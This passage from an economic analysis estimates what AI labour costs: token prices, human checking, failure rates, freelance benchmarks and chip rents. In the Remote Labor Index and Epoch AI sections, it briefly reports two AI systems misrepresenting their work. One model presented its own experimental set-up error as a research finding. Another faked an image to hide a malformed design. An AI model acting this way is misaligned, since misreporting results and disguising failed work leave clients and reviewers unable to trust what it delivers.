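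Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the lowest scores fell 1.7-fold, barely faster than chips improved, which suggests that the decline in prices will keep slowing. But those scores were already very cheap to reach, so developers had little reason to cut the price further. They would have a strong reason to do so for a billion-dollar workload.

### What could stop the fall

Some of the measured fall in price may be an artefact of exam questions leaking into training data, which can let a cheap new model match an expensive old one on the exam without being as able. Zhu looked for benchmarks on which newer models did suspiciously well given their overall ability, and flagged six of the nine that the test could assess. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in two of three versions of the analysis it roughly halved the gains in ability that produced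 the fall in adjusted prices. In the third, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. Studies that track the price of a score on a single exam are more exposed to this problem, because leaked questions from that exam would directly distort their results.

Small models may also be brittle, performing well on the test that researchers chose and poorly elsewhere. Phi 4 beat GPT-4 by 20 points on GPQA Diamond but narrowly missed its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Someone who needed a model at least as good as GPT-4 on both tests had to wait two more months for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of 12. That was still about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's price, so adding the second test made little difference to the price drop. Jobs require many abilities that none of these price studies tests, such as noticing when an instruction makes no sense.

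A model can also only get so small. Over ten years, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms compounds to 59,000-fold. If all of it came from using fewer parameters for each token, a model that now uses 37 billion would have to do the same work with about 630,000, roughly a two-hundredth of the number in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay coherent for a page. Gundlach and colleagues already see hints of a lower limit. Open-weight models without a mixture-of-experts design stopped improving at about 60% on GPQA Diamond, and they suspect that each expert in a mixture has to be at least a certain size to be useful.

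Developers can also save money by having models write less, but that has a limit too. In the legal memo priced earlier, removing all the reasoning would cut the output only from 12,000 tokens to 2,000. More expensive workloads have more reasoning to cut. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and a better model could save most of that by needing far less reasoning. A millionfold fall in price over ten years is therefore more plausible for a wasteful billion-dollar search than for a task that a small model already does in one short answer.

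The cost of electricity sets another floor on the price. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that each output token takes between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours, depending on the model's size. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million output tokens costs between 1 and 20 cents, which is at most half a percent of the $40 that Anthropic charges for a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. For the cheapest models, which cost between 1 and 10 cents per million input tokens, electricity may already be a substantial part of the cost. This floor falls as models need less computation, so it would stop prices from falling only if progress in algorithms and chips also stopped.

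These limits matter much more for a millionfold fall in price than for the smaller fall that would first make a system affordable. The system in the earlier example costs 100 times as much as a human, so its price would have to fall only twentyfold to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit. That would take less than a year at the rate Roodman and Bye found for new abilities, even allowing for the slowdown, and almost six years at the rate of Zhu's index.

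## What an hour of human work costs when AI does it

Cheaper tokens reduce only part of the cost of AI work. A firm that hands a task to AI also pays for failed attempts and for the people who write instructions, check results and fix mistakes. For many office tasks, those people probably cost more than the tokens.

### The cost of a finished task

The average cost of getting one task done properly is

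cost per finished task = (*N* × *k*) / *p* + *H*

where *N* is the number of tokens in one attempt, *k* is the price per token, *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *H* is the cost of the people who instruct, check and repair. Dividing by *p* allows for failures, since a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The cost ratio is this total divided by what a person would cost for the same task. AI is cheaper when the ratio is below 1.

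Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reconcile a supplier's accounts, a job that takes an employee three hours and costs $180 at $60 an hour. Each attempt by the agent uses 250,000 input tokens at $8 per million and 25,000 output tokens at $40 per million, which are the prices for Claude Fable 5.2. The agent succeeds three times in four. A manager who also costs $60 an hour spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking each attempt.

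| Item | Per attempt | Per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | $2 | $2.67 |
| Output tokens | $1 | $1.33 |
| Checking | $20 | $26.67 |
| Instructions (written once) | | $10.00 |
| Total | | $40.67 |

The cost ratio is 0.23, but it would be 0.02 if tokens were the only cost. Cutting the check from 20 minutes to ten would save the company $13, whereas free tokens would save $4. Paying more for tokens can also make sense if it saves the manager time. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs the model 2.5 times as fast for double the price. That would add $4 here, which four minutes less waiting would cover.

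The success rate matters much more than the token price. At 25% the task would cost $102, mostly because the manager would have to check four attempts. Below about 14% it would be cheaper to give the job to the employee.

The manager could also repair a failed attempt instead of running the agent again. Starting again costs about $31 on average, including the checks, so a repair is cheaper if it takes less than half an hour.

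### Repeated and unnoticed failures

These sums assume that the manager recognises every failure and that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, but neither assumption is quite true.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, so retrying may not help. Suppose the agent in the example always succeeds at reconciling three-quarters of the accounts and always fails at the rest. The company should then let it try once and give the failures to the employee. The average cost rises to $78, which is $33 for the instructions, the attempt and the check, plus a quarter of the employee's $180 cost.

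That is still a good deal. In general, it pays to try AI once before turning to a person if

cost of one attempt, with instructions and checking < *p* × cost of the person

In this case $33 is well below $135, which is three-quarters of $180. The rule holds even if retries aren't independent, but someone still has to notice the failures.

If the manager missed one failure in five, one in 16 accepted reconciliations would be wrong. The combined cost of tokens, instructions and checks would fall to about $39 per task, because the company would run fewer retries. But if each error cost $1,000 to fix later, errors would add an average of $62.50 per task.

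### Are the best models getting more expensive per hour?

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that AI's progress on longer tasks depends on spending that users couldn't afford. He notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, leading models came to have about 4,000 times as many parameters and to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency also improved, but the cost of the best results may still have risen faster than the length of the tasks.

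Ord defines an AI's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the AI's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. To calculate it, Ord used a METR chart from December 2025 or earlier that shows how each model's horizon grows with the budget per task. The hourly cost can't be calculated directly from METR's total spending, because METR looks for the best performance a model can reach by spending until the results stop improving, and sometimes spends far more than necessary.

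Each model has a "sweet spot" on the chart where its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the model's horizon. Ord treats a model as saturated when spending 10% more lengthens its horizon by only 1%.

| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

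Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, employers would have to wait longer after each new METR record before they could afford to use the ability it showed. The $350 for o3 is also the cost of an attempt that fails half the time.

The highest figures are all for OpenAI's reasoning models, whose costs METR estimated from the prices of o1, an earlier and expensive model. Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. Without those models, much of the upward trend would disappear.

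A critic of Ord's method used METR's records of individual runs to compare the token cost of each successful run with the human cost of the same task. For leading models, the median ratio of token cost to human cost was about 3% near the 50% horizon, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The two methods give very different results for the same model. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks that take a person one to two hours, the median run cost $1.29. On METR's chart, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The results differ because METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths. With a larger budget, GPT-5 completes some tasks of four hours or more, and these successes raise its estimated horizon, even though that horizon is still much shorter than four hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.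 The critic found that this overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, so errors of that kind could easily create a false trend.

The 3% figure underestimates the full cost because it covers only the tokens used in successful runs, and models may succeed mainly at cheap tasks. Including failed runs raised the ratio for o1 and o3, whose attempts at tasks they couldn't do were expensive, but there was still no upward trend.

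The critic's most useful test counted any run above a spending limit as a failure. With the limit at a quarter, an eighth or one thirty-second of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months, as they did without a limit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR's trend depends on ever higher spending. The critic had to estimate most costs from token counts and average prices, and METR had not run all the models with the same supporting software. But the resulting errors would have to differ greatly from one model to the next to hide a steep rise in costs.

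### How long an expensive ability stays expensive

Jean-Stanislas Denain makes a different reply in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Ord compared only models that were the best available at release, so the comparison leaves out how quickly cheaper models catch up. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

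Denain estimates that the cost usually falls 5- to 10-fold a year, close to several of the estimates in the previous section. At that rate, a task that first cost $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

Denain and Ord could both be right, because Denain tracks the price of an unchanged ability and Ord tracks the price of the newest one. How long employers must wait for a new ability to become as cheap as a human depends on its starting price and how fast that price falls. Ord's highest figure is $350 an hour for o3, against $120 for an engineer. At Denain's rates, o3's ability would match the engineer's cost in six to eight months. If the ratio of AI to human cost at release doubled every year, as Ord's argument might suggest, the wait would lengthen by about four or five months each year. That delay would still be modest compared with the 23 years between 2027 and 2050.

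To settle the dispute, METR or someone else would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same software and record the actual cost of every attempt, including failures. They would then plot cost ratios against release dates. Ord asked METR for much of this. The test should include tasks that take people a week or more, because the models in both analyses had horizons of hours. Until then, the records of individual runs are the better guide for software tasks, since they show what a user would have spent rather than the largest budget a user might have needed.

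### How failures add up on longer tasks

Even if tokens cost only 3% of human pay, long tasks could be expensive because AI fails at them more often. In an earlier analysis of METR's data, Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* hours then succeeds at a task of *t* hours with probability

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

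If an AI's chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by *h*, it needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average to complete a task of length *t*. Its cost per success therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of a person grows only in proportion to length.

With a 16-hour horizon and tokens at 3% of human pay, an 80-hour task would need 32 attempts, and the tokens would cost almost as much as the person. A 160-hour task, about a month's work, would need 1,024 attempts and cost 31 times as much as the person. Doubling the horizon would double the length of the longest task that AI could do for less than a person, while a tenfold cut in token prices would add only 53 hours.

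Ord thought the data only suggested a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton reanalysed them and found that a falling rate fits about as well, and Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. In Hamilton's version an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later hour. The equation becomes

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

where *κ* is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls. Hamilton's estimates are roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, who presumably learn more about a task as they work on it.

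METR's own curve gives a third answer. The table uses an assumed horizon of 16 hours and an assumed *κ* of 0.7 for the falling rate, along with the *b* of 0.83 calculated earlier for that curve.

| Task length | Attempts, constant rate | Attempts, falling rate | Attempts, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 hours | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 80 hours | 32 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
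| 160 hours | 1,024 | 32 | 7.8 |

The curves nearly agree for tasks up to the horizon length, where most of the data are, but differ 130-fold for a month's work. Whether a forecaster predicts that month-long tasks will be far too expensive or easily affordable therefore depends mainly on which curve they picked.

Companies also don't have to restart a month-long project whenever something goes wrong. Suppose a manager could divide the 160-hour task into ten 16-hour parts and check each before the next began. Even with a constant failure rate, the agent would need only 20 attempts at 16-hour parts, and the tokens would cost 6% of human pay instead of 31 times as much. If each check took a tenth as long as doing the part, the 20 checks would take 32 hours and raise the total to 26%, most of it for the manager's time. Some projects are harder to divide, though, and a mistake in the second part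 may not show up until the ninth.

### Freelance projects

Costs per success mean little if AI can't do work that a client would accept. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether it can, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each project included the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's completed version. Three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's, and the majority decided.

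Manus, the best agent in October 2025, passed evaluation on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Across the agents, evaluators found that 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files.

| Date | Best model | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
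| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic reported the November result when it released the model. Better models may not account for all of the improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by mid-2026 the testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its drafts. An employer could set up agents the same way, so the higher figures are still relevant to what AI can do in practice.

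The average project took a freelance professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. Ord's software engineer cost more than five times as much per hour. At $40 for an hour's worth of human work, AI would be much cheaper than the engineer but almost twice as expensive as the freelancer.

The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. By the rule given earlier, a client who tried it first on every project would save money only if each attempt, including the check, cost less than 15.8% of the average project price of $633, or $100. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit rises to $261. Most attempts presumably cost less than the cap. But the projects that AI can do may be cheaper than average. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. For a project at the median price of $200, the limit would be only $83, even at a 41.3% success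 rate.

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings called "autoflation". For each project, they take the lower of the professional's cost and the cost of any AI that completed it, then calculate how much the total cost of all 240 projects falls. This overstates a client's savings because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed.

Checking took the evaluators an average of 11.4 minutes, a tiny fraction of the time needed to do the work. But they could compare the AI's work with the professional's finished version, which a client who hired an AI would not have. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so about two-thirds of the work the judge approved must have been unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image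 generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, but the accompanying 3D model showed that the real design was malformed.

AI's success rates on the projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Models could finish some digital art and coding work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they struggled to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. For work this varied, the type of task is a better guide than its length to whether AI can do it. The index excludes tutoring, team management and other work that requires dealing with people, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do every remote job.

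### Drafts that almost meet the standard

Epoch AI's tests on its own work show how much the cost of using AI can depend on correcting its mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of the requirements the group sets for its employees. They still consider a 65% score a failed task, because someone would need to find and fix the mistakes in every draft.

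Some of the mistakes would be easy to miss. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer might have believed this without checking the set-up, and would have had to run the experiment again after finding the error.

Suppose such a task takes a person ten hours. If fixing the missing 35% took 35% of that time and checking the draft took an hour, the draft would save 5.5 hours. But Hong and colleagues suspect that the models may be meeting the easier requirements. If the remaining requirements take eight hours and checking takes two, the draft saves no time.

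The gap between the leading models widened in November. Hong graded the work by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, though Epoch AI's benchmark index ranks the two about equal. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and to rate their own output above better human work, so they are poorly suited to checking themselves.

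Savings can come suddenly once a model meets the required standard. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it. Raising a score from 65% to 82% may save a reviewer some time, but the last few points can make most repairs unnecessary.

### What companies spend

Some companies already report large AI bills. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). His team does deep-learning research, which needs a lot of computing power for experiments however many people it employs, so his comparison doesn't show that AI costs more than people for the same work. To compare those costs, we would need to know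 what the team produced with that computing power and how many people it would have taken to produce the same without it.

Uber's spending is closer to the cost of AI labour. The company used up its annual AI budget in four months as staff made more use of Anthropic's coding agent, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, $1,500 buys 12.5 hours of an engineer's time, so an engineer who reached the cap would have to save about three hours a week for the company to break even.

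Lower prices can also lead to higher bills. The consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%, which implies that total spending rose 2.75-fold. Rogelberg reports that companies were moving to newer models and giving agents more complex tasks. Companies could often choose a cheaper model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks.

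## Whether scarce computing power will keep the price up

AI can be cheap to run and still expensive to buy. Suppose an hour of chip time costs $1 to provide and does work that employers pay people $60 for. If there are too few chips to meet demand, employers will outbid each other until the rent is close to $60. This can happen without a monopoly, because thousands of separate chip owners would all charge the going rate, as landlords do in a crowded city.

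The rent on a chip depends on the least valuable job that chips are used for. Suppose each chip can do one person's work, and employers have 5 million jobs worth $100 an hour to them, 20 million worth $60 and 200 million worth $20.

| Chips available | Least valuable job that gets a chip | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | $100 | About $100 |
| 15 million | $60 | About $60 |
| 100 million | $20 | About $20 |
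| 300 million | None, as some chips stand idle | About $1 |

Quadrupling the supply from 6 million chips to 24 million would leave the rent at $60. Another 2 million would cut it to $20. Real jobs vary more smoothly in value, but the rent could still fall much more slowly than the number of chips grew.

Renting an AI chip currently costs far less per hour than employing a professional. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract in March 2026. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. That work costs about $1.20 in chip time, so the rent could rise fiftyfold before AI cost as much as an employee paid $60 an hour. The rent hasn't risen that far, presumably because AI can do only some of the employee's tasks and someone has to check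 the results. A human-level system would remove much of what is holding the rent down, and the rent would then depend on how many workers the available chips could replace.

### How many workers the chips could replace

The number of full-time workers is roughly

workers = *C* × *s* × *v* × 3,600 × 4.2 / *n*

where *C* is the number of chips running, *s* is the share used for inference, *v* is the number of tokens each chip produces per second and *n* is the number of tokens in an hour's work. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, and a chip that never stops works 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour week.

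Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

**Share used for inference.** OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-equipped developers total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If all five used half of their compute for inference, that half would be about 20% of the world's running chips. Many of the other chips do work such as choosing which posts and adverts people see, and their owners could switch some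 of them to cognitive labour if it paid better. The high case therefore assumes a 50% share.

A chip reads a request's input all at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to fetch the model and everything read so far from memory. One fetch of the model can serve many users, but each user's text has to be fetched separately, so long inputs slow the chip down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and adjusts the result to match real tests. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could together produce 6 billion output tokens a second (750 per H100-equivalent) if each 1,000 output tokens came with 25,000 tokens of input, as is typical for coding agents. With 128,000 tokens of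 input, they could produce only 500 million a second (about 60 per H100-equivalent).

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* reports that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running at the end of 2025 | 12 million | 16 million |
| Share used for inference | 20% | 50% |
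| Output tokens per second per chip | 60 | 750 |
| Tokens per hour of work | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Full-time workers | 2 million | 900 million |

The high case is close to Milkweed's figure of roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide, and the low case is close to the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. Most of the gap comes from the last two inputs, and guesses about them can change quickly. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* first assumed 140 million tokens for an eight-hour day, then cut the figure to about 10 million.

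Other methods give results between the two. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference could do the work of 7 million people (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million), or about 15 people per chip. At that rate, 20% of the 16 million chips could do the work of 47 million people. Milkweed's half-hour rule gives 27 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives only 6.8 million. One of its methods divides AI companies' revenue by the monthly cost of a digital worker, which measures what customers were buying rather than what the chips could do.

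These figures apply only to tasks that AI can do, and a human-level system may be slower than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is probably a much larger model, cost 7.5 times as much per output token in the spring of 2026. If human-level AI needed ten times the chip time per token, every estimate would be a tenth as large.

### If compute keeps doubling

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Growth has since slowed, and by the autumn the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity will tend towards the same rate, which would leave it much smaller in 2030 than if it had kept doubling every seven months.

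| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case, doubling every 7 months | 2 million | 23 million | 830 million |
| Low case, doubling every 9 months | 2 million | 14 million | 220 million |
| 15 workers per chip, doubling every 7 months | 47 million | 510 million | 18 billion |
| 15 workers per chip, doubling every 9 months | 47 million | 300 million | 4.8 billion |

In the high case, there would be enough chips for every knowledge worker within a few months of the end of 2025. In the low case, there wouldn't be enough until early 2031 at the faster pace, or the summer of 2032 at the slower one. If the work needed ten times as much chip time, that would add about two years.

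More efficient software and faster memory would bring those dates forward. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. This suggests that the low case could reach a billion workers by the end of 2029, assuming the same model does the same work. But developers have so far used much of each gain to run larger models that reason for longer.

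### Rents rose in 2026 while tokens got cheaper

In May 2026 Epoch AI warned of a "compute crunch". It estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. It expected large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

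The tenfold figure is weak evidence of a shortage, because it counts tokens that providers delivered. Supply must have kept up, probably through smaller models and better use of existing chips. Some of the growth also came from customers buying more as prices fell.

Rents for chips are better evidence. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, found that the one-year H100 rent rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. By March it was almost impossible to find spare chips for any length of contract, and some tenants were subletting theirs. SemiAnalysis also helps to arrange rentals and sells data to investors, so it has some stake in a busy market, but other sources also show rents rising. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott,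 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% in October.

Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median advertised rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The models on offer change from month to month, and part of the rise happened because better chips joined the newest group.

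Businesses nevertheless paid less per token. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price paid by American customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. OpenAI had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Anthropic had also announced cuts. The leading models' share of use also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% by September, as companies made cheaper models the default for their staff.

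Chip rents can rise while token prices fall if each chip does more work. A chip that rents for 30% more but does 1.8 times as much agent work costs 28% less per unit of work. The 41% fall in Ramp's data was larger and took only six months, so buyers trading down to cheaper models and thinner margins probably account for much of it.

The average price of Anthropic's tokens jumped when it launched its flagship Fable 5, and OpenAI's jumped when it launched its flagship Sol in July, but both then fell back. In November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a list price a fifth lower than its predecessor's. Epoch AI was therefore right about customers moving to smaller models, but the leading models have not stayed more expensive. Anthropic dealt with the shortage of computing power partly by lowering usage limits at peak hours.

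Rogelberg reports that total spending doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, even though the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. Companies then began to economise. Uber had already capped what each employee could spend, and Amazon and Meta dropped the leaderboards that had encouraged staff to use more tokens. In August the top 1% of spenders on Ramp, which provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut spending per employee by almost 10%. They still spent about $7,200 per employee per month, nearly five times Uber's cap.

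### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power made so many new uses worthwhile. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the same effect in spending on AI.

Whether it applies depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is *e*, halving the price multiplies use by 2^*e*, so a company that runs 1,000 AI tasks a month at $1 each would run 1,000 × 2^*e* tasks a month at 50 cents each.

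| Elasticity | Tasks after the cut | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | $707 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $2,000 |

When the price falls, the bill rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. In Bain's figures, the price halved and use rose 5.5-fold, which would imply an elasticity of about 2.5 if the lower price were the only cause. But models also became able to do more and each task came to use more tokens, so the true elasticity must have been lower, though it may still have been above 1.

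The same arithmetic applies to chips. If better software halves the chip time per task and customers then run four times as many tasks, they need twice as many chips. Chip rents rise, and part of the saving goes to chip owners instead of customers. If customers ran only 41% more tasks, demand for chips would fall, and so would rents.

The elasticity probably won't stay the same as AI gets cheaper. A company needs its accounts reconciled only once, so a further price cut wouldn't make it buy more reconciliations. But when AI becomes cheaper than people for a whole occupation, employers have a reason to move all of that work to AI. A small price cut around that point could add millions of jobs' worth of demand. Each occupation that AI learned to do would therefore keep rents up until there were enough chips to do the work.

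### Who keeps the margin

The price of tokens covers the cost of producing them and the profits of several companies, including the model's developer, the data centre's owner, and the chip's designer and manufacturer.

Competition between developers can lower the price only by cutting the developer's margin. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its GPT models after serving costs, while the developer of Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. Removing OpenAI's entire margin would roughly halve the price, which is a much smaller change than the fiftyfold rise in rents that a severe chip shortage could cause.

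Developers' margins are already under pressure. Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI for most of 2026, which suggests some power over its price, but OpenAI was winning a growing share of use by charging less. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Few American businesses had switched to them; only 3.6% of those on Ramp used open-weight or Chinese models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Even so, a developer would struggle to overcharge for long when customers can switch to a comparable open-weight model about four months later. OpenAI's finance chief said in September that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

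Open-weight models do little to relieve a chip shortage, because they need chips too. If a free model matched the best closed one while chips were scarce, employers would bid for chips to run it, and most of the money that had gone to the closed model's developer would go to chip owners. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

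Leading developers could also outbid the companies that host open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. They keep some of the compute they rent for their own work. A developer that expects AI researchers to produce a better model may value a chip more for that research than for routine work such as reconciling accounts, and other buyers would have to match its bid.

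Sellers could also change what they charge for. OpenAI's finance chief would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. A seller without close rivals could then keep the savings from more efficient models. But if several sellers can do the work equally well, its price should fall much as the price of tokens does.

### What limits the supply of chips

High rents encourage companies to build more data centres, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips. Shortages of other components can be just as damaging. In early 2026 contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis explains that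 server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres even though they could have rented out every chip.

AI developers may run short of money before they run short of electricity or chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of world output, and it took up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if that spending more than doubled every year.

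Human-level AI would make such spending much easier to finance. By Milkweed's rule, an H100 does two hours of expert work in an hour. If employers paid $60 per hour of expert work, a chip running nonstop would earn about $1 million a year. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, plus the cost of the building and equipment around it. Investors would readily fund more chips at those returns, so factory capacity and construction would be the main limits.

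Losses on data-centre debt could make computing power scarcer by the time human-level AI arrives. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds for new data centres could be vulnerable if token prices fall too far. If lenders lost money and withdrew, AI would be cheap for a year or two while the owners of existing chips competed for customers. But fewer new data centres would open afterwards, so the shortage would be worse if human-level AI arrived then.

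### When the price would fall

The price of AI labour would fall suddenly if the first human-level system ran on existing chips about as efficiently as the high case assumes, and several developers had such a system within months of each other. Those chips could then run hundreds of millions of AI workers at once. Slow adoption by employers would add to the glut, since chips are scarce only if enough companies are ready to use them.

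The price of AI labour is more likely to fall gradually if chips can do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people when the system arrives. If each chip did the work of 15 people, capacity would reach a billion workers between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2029. Until then, AI would do the best-paid work first, and its price would fall as it took on less valuable work. Software engineers would face cheap competition before bookkeepers did, but the price would stay well above the cost of running the chips.

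In the low case, if a system arrived at the end of 2027, there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of only 14–23 million workers, or a tenth of that if the system needed ten times as much chip time. The price of its work could then stay near professional pay into the 2030s, particularly if one company were well ahead or if developers kept most of their chips for research.

The arrival date therefore affects how fast the price would fall. If human-level AI came in 2027, chips could well be scarce, and cognitive labour might not become cheap until years later. If it came in 2040, after another decade of building computing capacity, chips would probably be plentiful, and employers would have far less time between the first demonstration and AI becoming cheaper than their staff.

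## What cheap AI labour does to wages in economic models

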